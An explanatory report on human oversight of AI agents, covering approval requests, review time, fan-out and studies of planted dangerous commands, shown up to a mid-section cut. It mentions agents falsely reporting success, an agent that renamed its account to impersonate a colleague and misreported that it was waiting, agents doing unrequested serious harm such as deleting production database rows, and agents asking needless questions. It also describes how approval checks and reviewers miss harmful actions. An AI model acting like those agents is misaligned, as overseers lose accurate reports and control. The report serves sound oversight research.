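# Human oversight of AI agents: what intervention costs and how far tools can reduce it

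## How human review of an AI agent is arranged

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next, until it marks the task complete or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, help sales staff with customer care and prepare requests for insurance approval, and some laboratories use them to run long analyses. Human oversight is what people do to keep an agent's work within bounds and find out whether it is right. They approve plans and single actions, answer the agent's questions, take over when it goes wrong, and check the finished work. An intervention is any point at which a person approves, refuses, answers, corrects or takes over.

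Intervening in an AI agent's work takes time, often that of the person the agent is meant to relieve. The review burden is the share of cases or actions that a person must look at, or the time this takes. Many engineers are now trying to reduce this burden, but some of their methods only hide things from the reviewer without removing any real work. Identifying those methods requires a fairly exact understanding of how review works.

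### The agent, the harness and the trace

A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, runs its actions, keeps its state, enforces permissions and records what happens. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for a harness. It must keep a loop of reasoning, action and observation going, give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, and manage what enters and leaves the text the model can read. It must also contain at least one control that holds whether or not the model follows its instructions. This last condition matters most for oversight, because a model that runs into an obstacle may falsely report success. Macedo considers an instruction not to do so the weakest kind of control. Ordinary code that compares the report with the actual files is much stronger.

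Suppose a firm sells a small subscription at $30 a month and a large one at $60. A customer who upgrades halfway through the month should pay $15, which is half the new price minus the unused half of the old one. Several customers complain because the firm charged them $30 instead. A developer starts a coding agent, tells it that mid-month upgrades cost too much, and asks it to find and fix the bug.

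The agent first has the harness search the code for "upgrade", open two files and run the existing tests. Each request for an action, such as a command, a file edit or a web request, is a tool call. The harness runs the call and returns the output to the model, which selects the next one. After a dozen more calls, the agent has found a function that leaves out the credit for the unused days. It corrects the function, adds a test for the $15 case, runs all the tests again and submits the change. A second developer reads the change and merges it into the firm's product.

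The harness keeps a trace, an ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and changes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this a trajectory and write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂ and so on, where each a is an action, each o is the result the agent observed, and each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that point. The states are only partly observable, so a trace can show that the agent queried a billing database and got 412 rows back without showing what else the database held.

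### Where a person can enter

The developer can first intervene before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the harness normally blocks edits to the source code. The developer can accept the plan and let the agent proceed, accept it but review every edit, send it back with comments, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. A misunderstanding takes little work to correct at this stage. If the plan for the billing fault ends with "recalculate this month's invoices", the developer can delete that line before any invoice changes.

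An approval request is a pause in which the harness waits for a person to allow or refuse a plan or a tool call. Fixed rules or an automatic check settle many tool calls without an approval request. Running tests on the developer's own machine hardly needs a person's approval, for example, but running a script that rewrites invoices in the live database does. An automatic check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through.

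The agent may also need to ask a person something the code doesn't settle, such as whether a correction should apply to invoices that customers have already paid. Anthropic's developer kit gives the model a tool for asking one to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and the application can let the person type a different answer. Subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job, lack this tool, so they can't ask a person directly. Engineers use the term escalation for when the software passes a case or a decision to a person, whether because the agent asked or because a rule required it.

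In all these cases the agent waits until someone answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human-in-the-loop checkpoint as a point at which execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Under monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches. If the developer sees it start to edit the tax module, she can stop it, type a correction or finish the job by hand. If she is away, the edit goes ahead. How much that matters depends on whether the action can be undone. A refund is harder to reverse once the money has left the bank, but edits to a private copy of the code can be reviewed later. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits without asking and leaves the user to read the differences afterwards.

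Review of the finished work delays the merge, but the agent has already stopped. The second developer now has the changed function, a new test and passing results. Suppose some customers got the small plan at half price. They paid $15 for the month, so the unused half is worth $7.50, and an upgrade should cost them $22.50. The agent's function credits everyone with half the list price, so these customers pay $15 for the upgrade and the firm loses $7.50 on each. A specification is the written statement of what the result must do, and checks run against it. Here it consisted of the developer's one-line request and the tests, neither of which mentions discounts.

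The change passes the checks but is not what the firm meant. It lacks semantic correctness, which means that a result matches what the person intended. An error that passes every available automatic check is called a silent defect. The second developer will catch this one if she happens to think of discounts.

If earlier review misses the mistake, the last chance to catch it is an audit. Three months later, an accountant notices that upgrade revenue is short, and an auditor opens the trace. Observability is how much a person can learn from the record about what the agent did and why it matters, during the run or afterwards. If the trace shows that the agent opened the discount table and then ignored it, the auditor can reconstruct the mistake quickly. If the harness kept only the final edit, the auditor can see little more than that the function is wrong.

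A complete record helps only if someone uses it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures describe agents, so they do not measure how well human auditors would have done with the same traces.

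### One approval request, step by step

Suppose the agent has corrected the function and now asks to run a script that recalculates the 412 affected invoices in the live database.

1. The harness intercepts the call before anything runs. Claude Code first consults the rules that forbid calls, the mode that the user has chosen and the rules that permit calls, and puts to the person only what these leave open. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, the developer marks a tool as always needing approval or supplies a function that decides call by call.

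2. The harness saves the state of the run. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents from the company LangChain, a component called the checkpointer writes the state to storage under an identifier, so that the harness can find it again. LangChain recommends durable storage such as a database for production.

3. The harness shows the person what it is about to run. Anthropic's kit hands over the name of the tool and its input, and whoever builds the application decides how to present them. The developer at the billing firm might see a bare command with a file name in it. She might also see "412 invoices, live database, refunds of $6,180", which is a good deal easier to judge.

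4. The run waits. Both LangGraph and Anthropic's kit will wait indefinitely. If the answer may take days, the harness can shut the process down and start again later from the saved state.

5. The person answers and the harness records the decision. Yes and no are not the only answers. Anthropic's list includes approving with a changed input, approving and adding a rule so that matching calls skip the request next time, refusing with a reason, proposing another way, and giving the agent a new instruction altogether. An answer that adds a rule also decides requests that nobody has seen yet.

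6. The harness resumes. After an approval it runs the call and returns the result to the model. After a refusal it passes on the person's reason, and the model can try something else.

A developer who wants a time limit in step 4 has to decide what happens if nobody responds before it expires. The cautious choice is to deny the call. In unattended runs, Claude Code does this by default when a call needs approval and nobody has arranged a way to give it.

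### Lost state and unanswered requests

Resuming is harder than pausing. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the surrounding block of code from the top, so whatever came before the pause runs again. If the block writes "correction started" into the firm's ledger and then requests approval, the ledger gets two entries. LangChain advises developers to put actions with lasting effects after the pause, or to write them so that repeating them has no further effect. It also advises them to reread prices, stocks and policies after a long wait. If the developer approves Friday's request on Monday, she may be relying on outdated information, because customers could have paid or disputed some of the 412 invoices over the weekend.

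*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks resume an interrupted run, using fixed test programs without a language model. LangGraph repeated recorded work after the operating system killed the process, but not after an ordinary pause. CrewAI reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation, and pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. No two frameworks behaved alike, so moving an approval procedure from one to another may change, without warning, what an approval triggers.

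Khan also had several processes resume one paused run at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. When the processes ran on two separate machines, both machines carried out the action in all ten trials. At the billing firm, this would mean that two servers act on the same approval and 412 customers are refunded twice. Khan's fix has the first process claim the approval in shared storage and blocks the others before they run anything.

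In a subtler version of the fault, the software uses one approval twice but the action takes effect only once. The amount of money moved is correct, but an auditor would find a record of two authorised runs when a person had authorised only one. Khan gives no estimate of how often either fault occurs in live systems.

Sometimes an agent gets no answer because its question never reached the right person. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it had logged into "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. It included no check that the message had reached the right person. Restoring a saved state would have been of limited use, because restoring the agent's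 memory does not change the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

### Approval at the launch: Brieflow-auto

One way to arrange review is to have a coding agent stop for individual commands. In *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) describe a different arrangement, which they built for a laboratory method that links genetic changes to changes in the appearance of cells. One such experiment produces terabytes of microscope images, which take days to analyze. Their harness, Brieflow-auto, lets a coding agent operate an existing analysis program and concentrates the researcher's involvement at the start.

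The researcher describes the experiment in a structured file. The harness then fills in 212 parameters from that file, the laboratory's usual values and trials on the images, and asks the researcher only when a fact is missing. In the two runs whose interview records survive, the researcher answered 6 and 9 questions. The researcher then sees a review that lists each value with its source, the remaining gaps and the planned computing resources, and nothing starts until the researcher approves it. Di Bernardo and colleagues counted the questions but did not measure how long it takes to read a plan with 212 entries properly.

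After the launch, the analysis passes through seven modules. In each one, the agent sets the parameters, and the harness validates them, runs the module and checks the output. The harness applies fixed remedies to known failures. For example, if a job runs out of memory, the harness raises the memory by a bounded amount and resumes the job. If a failure is unknown or the output misses a quality threshold, the run pauses for a person. Under the protocol, the agent may not change the thresholds, edit the analysis program during a run, retry an unknown failure or guess a fact that only the researcher knows. If the agent finds a fault in the program, it files a report with a proposed correction for the program's maintainers to review.

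Di Bernardo and colleagues learned that agents failed mainly because they lost track of the run's state, and seldom because they lacked instructions, so they used scripts to keep track of it. A script determines whether a module is complete or a job may resume, even if the agent disagrees. A decision journal marks each important choice as automatic, the agent's judgement or the researcher's decision, so that another researcher can later see who or what made it.

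The team reran five experiments that people had analysed by hand. The harness runs produced between 3.8% and 39.2% more cells that the program could confidently assign to a single gene. This measures yield, as Di Bernardo and colleagues point out, and does not establish that the assignments were accurate. They then tried the harness on a drug experiment that the program was not designed to handle. Of the eleven corrections they list from that work, six concerned problems that had raised no error message. In one, the program had added up whole columns of a sample plate instead of reporting each well separately, and an audit of the quality figures found the mistake. The rule that unknown failures pause the run could not have helped, because the software had detected no failure.

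### How deployed systems are arranged

In 2025, most agents in commercial use took few steps before a person intervened. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, narrowed the sample to the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot phase, and interviewed 20 teams at length. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluate their agents, and they could name several methods. Of these, 74% (about 23 people) named human checking, 52% named a second language model as judge, and 42% named fixed rules.

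In the interviews, teams said they deliberately kept step counts low because problems were complex, the agent's planning varied from run to run, and long runs took too long. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent recommends repairs to running services, and engineers carry them out. Another team's agent writes bug reports and cannot change the live system. Pan and colleagues found their respondents largely through their own professional networks and caution against treating the figures as fixed rates. Their interviewees used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

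Usage records give a more mixed picture than survey answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed Claude Code sessions and tool calls from customers' own agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

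Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the company notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction anyway. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users were following closely or were away during the other 91% of turns. Customers' agents seem to be supervised less on harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted a person as involved when none was.

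Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. When people interrupted, they most often supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%). These figures do not measure whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic does not claim that it did.

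All these records come from a period when Claude Code asked users to approve actions by default, and users had to change a setting to stop the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode in which an automatic check reviews actions in the user's place. Later versions extend this default to interactive sessions on every plan. The new mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The February figures for approvals and for the agent's own questions therefore both describe the earlier default.

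## What an intervention costs in time

The developer at the billing firm needs about a second to click "approve" when the agent asks to recalculate the 412 invoices. The request costs a good deal more than that second, and the rest is easier to see as a sum:

T = N + C + D + I + W + R

- N (noticing) is the time a person spends finding out that an agent needs help, and which agent.
- C (context) is the time it takes to recall the task and read enough of the trace to judge the request.
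- D (deciding) is the time it takes to work out an answer and type it.
- I (idle time) is how long the agent stands still, from the request to the answer.
- W (watching) is the time a person spends looking at the agent when nothing turns out to be wrong.
- R (repair) is the time people later spend finding and undoing errors that review missed.

Five of these terms measure minutes of a person's attention, while idle time measures delay. Idle time overlaps with the first three because the agent also waits while the person reads. It should count fully if someone needs the result at once, and hardly at all if the agent asks at midnight about work due on Friday.

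The numbers in this example are invented. The developer is at lunch when the request arrives. She spends 1 minute noticing it, 6 recovering the context and 3 deciding, and the agent waits 55 minutes in all. Earlier she watched the agent for 12 minutes and saw nothing wrong. Three months later, the discount error takes the firm six hours to repair. If one run in twenty leaves such an error behind, repair adds an average of 18 minutes per run. The total is 95 minutes, made up of 55 of waiting and 40 of attention, and the request accounts for only 10 of those 40. If a quicker approval let such an error through in two runs out of twenty, it would add another 18 minutes of repair to the average run, more than the 10 minutes of attention the request took.

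These terms roughly match what developers do in practice. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and had them draw the process. Their framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting the agent), fixing by hand, and updating the reusable guidance that the agent will read next time. The sum above leaves out planning because it comes before any intervention. But in online discussions, Park and colleagues found developers who concentrated their effort in planning to manage the later stages, so some of the time that a tool appears to save may have moved into planning.

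### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of people and robots have a measure of how far one person's attention stretches. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from a robot's neglect tolerance (NT), which is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time a person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out:

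FO = (IE + NT) / IE = NT/IE + 1

A person repeatedly attends to each robot for IE minutes and then leaves it to work alone for NT minutes. Each robot therefore takes up IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the number of robots one person has time for.

For an AI agent, NT is the time between its requests, and IE is the time a person takes to notice, understand and answer one. The numbers in this table are invented.

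| Case | Minutes alone | Minutes of attention | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent approval requests | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Rare approval requests | 180 | 4 | 46 |
| Rare requests, then 30 minutes of reading | 180 | 34 | 6.3 |
| Rare requests, then 10 minutes of reading | 180 | 14 | 13.9 |

Removing most approval requests raises the number of agents one person can supervise from 6 to 46 only if nobody reads the results. If the person spends half an hour reading after each three-hour stretch of an agent's work, they can again supervise only about six agents, now because of the time final review takes. To supervise 46 agents at 34 minutes each, every agent would have to work alone for more than 25 hours, and reading a day's work would presumably take longer than half an hour.

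Fan-out can also rise without any gain in output. Olsen and Goodrich note that a person can ignore a robot for longer if it drives more slowly. An agent that took 40 minutes instead of 20 to do the same work would raise fan-out from 6 to 11, but the person would still answer one request every four minutes. The attention each job needs limits output. At 34 minutes per job, a reviewer can finish 14 jobs in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running.

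A 20-minute agent run is realistic for some users. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, mentions two developers whose agents ran for 15 to 25 minutes, which was long for the group interviewed.

### Why the real number is lower

The "plus one" in the formula counts the agent the person is dealing with. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a later version of the measure, which divides the time a robot is active by the time each interaction takes. An agent that has stopped for approval is not active, so the first row of the table gives 20/4, or five active agents, with a sixth waiting for its answer.

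That still assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals. If the working stretches and answering times instead vary randomly around averages of 20 and 4 minutes, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of almost six minutes before the person starts on a request. On average, only about four of the six agents are working at any moment, although the person is free for about a fifth of the time.

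Interaction effort also grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing which robot to help, acquiring the context, planning what to do and expressing the instruction. They describe acquiring context as "probably the largest contributor" to the upper limit on fan-out. Software can choose the next robot for the user, but the user may then need longer to understand the situation because they don't know why that robot was chosen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found a similar burden in a survey of developers who use coding agents. 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 59% said the same about understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Most still found agents worth having, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

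Neglect tolerance is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it got there or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because, as videotapes of users showed, people redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or distrusted it and set it shorter goals. A coding agent that can run for three hours will likewise have a shorter neglect tolerance if its developer checks on it every twenty minutes.

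### Measured times for short checks

Direct measurements of review time are scarce. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives one for agents that search the web and write reports. A separate language model, the guard, checks the user's request, the research plan, each source and the finished report, and attaches a confidence score to each verdict. If the score falls below a threshold, a person can accept the verdict, change it or rewrite the content.

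Reviewers took about 53 seconds to check a source and 57 seconds to check a report. On a test set of 828 requests, the system called on a person 45 to 94 times (5.4% to 11.4% of requests), depending on the language model. Most of these calls concerned sources, and one or two per run concerned a plan. At the measured speeds, checking the sources and reports took roughly 37 to 80 minutes for the whole test set, averaging a few seconds per request.

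That takes little time, but these were narrow checks of safety and quality, and nobody can verify the claims of a research report in 57 seconds. People overruled the guard only once or twice per run, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that its verdicts are usually right even when its confidence is low. The reviewers may also have gone along with a verdict that was already on the screen. The guard missed 41% to 61% of the harmful finished reports. The review burden was low partly because no person was called in when the guard was confident but wrong.

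### Measured times for agent-written code

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues review before someone merges it into the product. Pull requests have timestamps, so researchers can study them in bulk. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the largest company study here, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

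By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. After the target was set, those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They also drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

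The 20% is elapsed time, which includes the hours a pull request sits overnight with nobody working on it. He and colleagues warn that the labelled changes may have been harder in ways their controls missed. The true difference may be larger, because late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically, which shortened the delay for many pull requests.

People at this company probably gave less attention to each change. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. In terms of the sum, people spent less time on C and D for each change, but it is unclear whether R grew. Reversals and follow-up fixes did not become more common, but He and colleagues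 regard these as coarse measures that miss production incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

The time people spend on review is even harder to measure in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Of those with a review, 59% had been reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers may have checked some pull requests without leaving a comment, but with so few recorded human reviews, the time to merge is a poor guide to the time people spent. Review practice has also been changing quickly. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, and only 13% did so in February 2026.

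Studies disagree on whether AI-generated code goes through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference, perhaps because it compared each author's AI-written changes with the same author's other work.

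Reviewers also spend their time differently on AI-written pull requests. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each took, with 1 as the most. Running or trying out the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell. The ranks are relative, so they don't show whether total review time increased.

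Suspicion of AI-written code may itself add to review time. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Participants rested their eyes on labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, barely changed. The researchers did not score how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful. The results do suggest that when a company labels AI-written changes, the label could cause part of the delay in reviewing them.

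The fan-out formula needs the minutes of attention per agent-written change, which none of these studies gives. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure this. Developers would review agent-written changes with the changed lines alone, the original prompt, a short explanation, or the full session record, and the researchers would record review time and defects found.

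### Watching and needless questions

Watching is harder to measure than review because it often leaves no record. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers using a coding agent on unfamiliar code. They categorized watching the agent run separately from inspecting its changes, so each can be timed. The time developers spend on either does not show how well they understand the code. One developer could not explain their code even though it passed most of the tests.

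An agent can also waste people's attention by asking about things it already knows. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, built a small test with known right answers. The agent sees three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and must either act or ask one question. Each request is used twice with identical wording, once when only one item fits it and once when more than one does.

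In a study by Zavattari and colleagues, four of the five model families asked a needless question on 82% to 93% of the clear requests. The fifth, Phi-4, did so on about a third. These rates do not describe agents in general, because the models were small (2 to 14 billion parameters) and the researchers had selected the five families from thirteen for sometimes asking and sometimes acting on clear requests. In four of the five families, the model asked even though its internal activity represented the request as clear.

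To find out whether a remedy saves a supervisor any work, Zavattari and colleagues define a burden:

B = (W + 2I) / N

Here N is the number of episodes, W is the number the overseer watched, and I is the number of those in which it intervened. Each intervention counts as much as watching two episodes. The Intervention Reduction Rate is the relative fall in the burden, B, after a change to the agent. In one run with Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, which gives a burden of (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. Retraining part of the model reduced the burden by 28%, to 0.290. The agent's total failures fell much further, from 28 to 10. Watching made up three quarters of the original burden, and the overseer reduced its watching only slowly as its trust in the agent recovered.

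The measure leaves out the work of repairing failures. Failures in episodes that nobody watched add nothing to it, so an overseer that watched no episodes would have a burden of zero. Zavattari and colleagues therefore report total failures alongside the measure.

The overseer was a fixed rule with access to the right answers, standing in for a person. To check the rule, two human annotators, one of them the first author, made their own judgments without seeing its verdicts. Agreement was between 0.90 and 0.97 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the independent annotator's judgments, one remedy cut interventions by 81%, compared with 87% by the rule's. No one compared how the simulated overseer divided its attention, or how quickly it regained trust, with the behavior of real supervisors.

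Telling one of the models, Qwen, not to ask unnecessary questions raised the burden by 1% to 20% in all three runs. A more invasive method cut the burden by 73% to 91% and left most of the legitimate questions in place. It monitored the model's internal activity and pushed the model towards acting whenever that activity indicated that the request was clear and a question was about to follow. However, it also made the model act slightly more often on ambiguous requests, in one run 11 times instead of 8 out of about 100. The burden formula counts that mistake the same as a needless question, although shipping the wrong draft is plainly worse.

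The harness, rather than the model, caused another kind of needless question. In 45% to 67% of episodes, agents asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again because the harness had not shown them their earlier question. Once it did, the repeat questions disappeared in both models that Zavattari and colleagues retested.

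## What people miss when they approve and review

Time spent on approval requests and code review is worthwhile only if people notice when something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting dangerous commands among ordinary approval requests and by planting defects in finished code. In both cases, people missed most of the planted problems.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a test of approval requests before it made its automatic check the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

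The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), a false-negative rate of about 86%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a false-negative rate of about 11%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction.

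| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either were enough to stop a command, people and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check stopped alone. People refused only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming to people too.

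Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The experiment gives little support for that advice, unless people read more carefully when they know a mistake would be serious. They may well do so, but the experiment could not have shown it, because the testers were not working on their own projects and some may have assumed that no command could do damage in a test environment. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more commands.

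Other features of the design may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them, and a command swapped in at random presumably had little to do with their task, which should have made it easier to notice. With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so these design questions matter more than sample size.

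Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could come from a small group who read every request or a large group who read one now and then. The difference matters to an employer, who could assign the reviewing to a careful minority if there is one. The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible explanation, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. The published results do not include how often testers or the check refused harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because someone who refused everything would have scored 100%.

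Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results in the post that announced the new default. On his blog the next day, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that people tire of confirming actions. He pointed out that the check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the agent resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

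Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and some may have approved by hand because the work was risky. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged mild cases more readily in one mode than in the other.

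### What approval rates can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are inattentive. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A developer who studied every request and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, and a developer who never looked would approve 100%. The rate depends mostly on the share of requests that are harmless. It also covers only the requests that people see, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because all of them should have been refused.

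The 39% is harder to interpret, since a plan can be safe and correct but still unwelcome. The developer at the billing firm might reject one because she prefers a smaller change, or because reading it reminded her of something she forgot to mention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 65% said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A plan is a good place to spot a misunderstanding, and it is written in sentences about a task the reader knows.

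The contrast suggests that Claude Code's users don't accept everything it puts in front of them, since they often push back on what the agent should do next. It doesn't show whether they also catch more of what is wrong with a plan. Testing that would require planting flawed plans, as Anthropic planted commands, and counting how many people sent them back.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 105 respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

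Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. All these figures are self-reported, and developers who know the risks may simply be more candid about their habits.

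Developers who inspected the changed lines in the agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without a close look. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more without looking, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

### When people refuse more often

Some approval requests are hard to judge however carefully a person reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 in which the approval request gave the user too little information. Such requests show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. Missing information cannot explain much of Anthropic's result, since those commands were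 clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, but it suggests that even attentive people will miss some harmful calls in real work.

People do better when requests are readable and bad ones are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people from outside the software industry. In one part of the study, 34 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. They allowed or denied each of 18 actions, which the screen described in plain words, including any amount or recipient. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

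The participants blocked about 60% of those seven actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight.

Almost two in five of the requests in Yan's study were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People who keep finding bad requests have a reason to keep reading. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do, which may have made them more careful, and several of the seven actions were matters of personal preference, such as buying travel insurance for $12. The 60% and the 13.6% therefore measure rather different things, but the gap between them still makes it unlikely that people refuse so few requests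 simply because they are bad at judging them.

Reviewers also catch serious problems outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code. However, the institute warns that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance.

### Silent defects in finished code

A reviewer of finished code has more time than someone answering an approval request, and can run the code as well as read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people use these advantages. Each of the 36 participants built six small Python functions with the help of a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. In the other two, the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants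 could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

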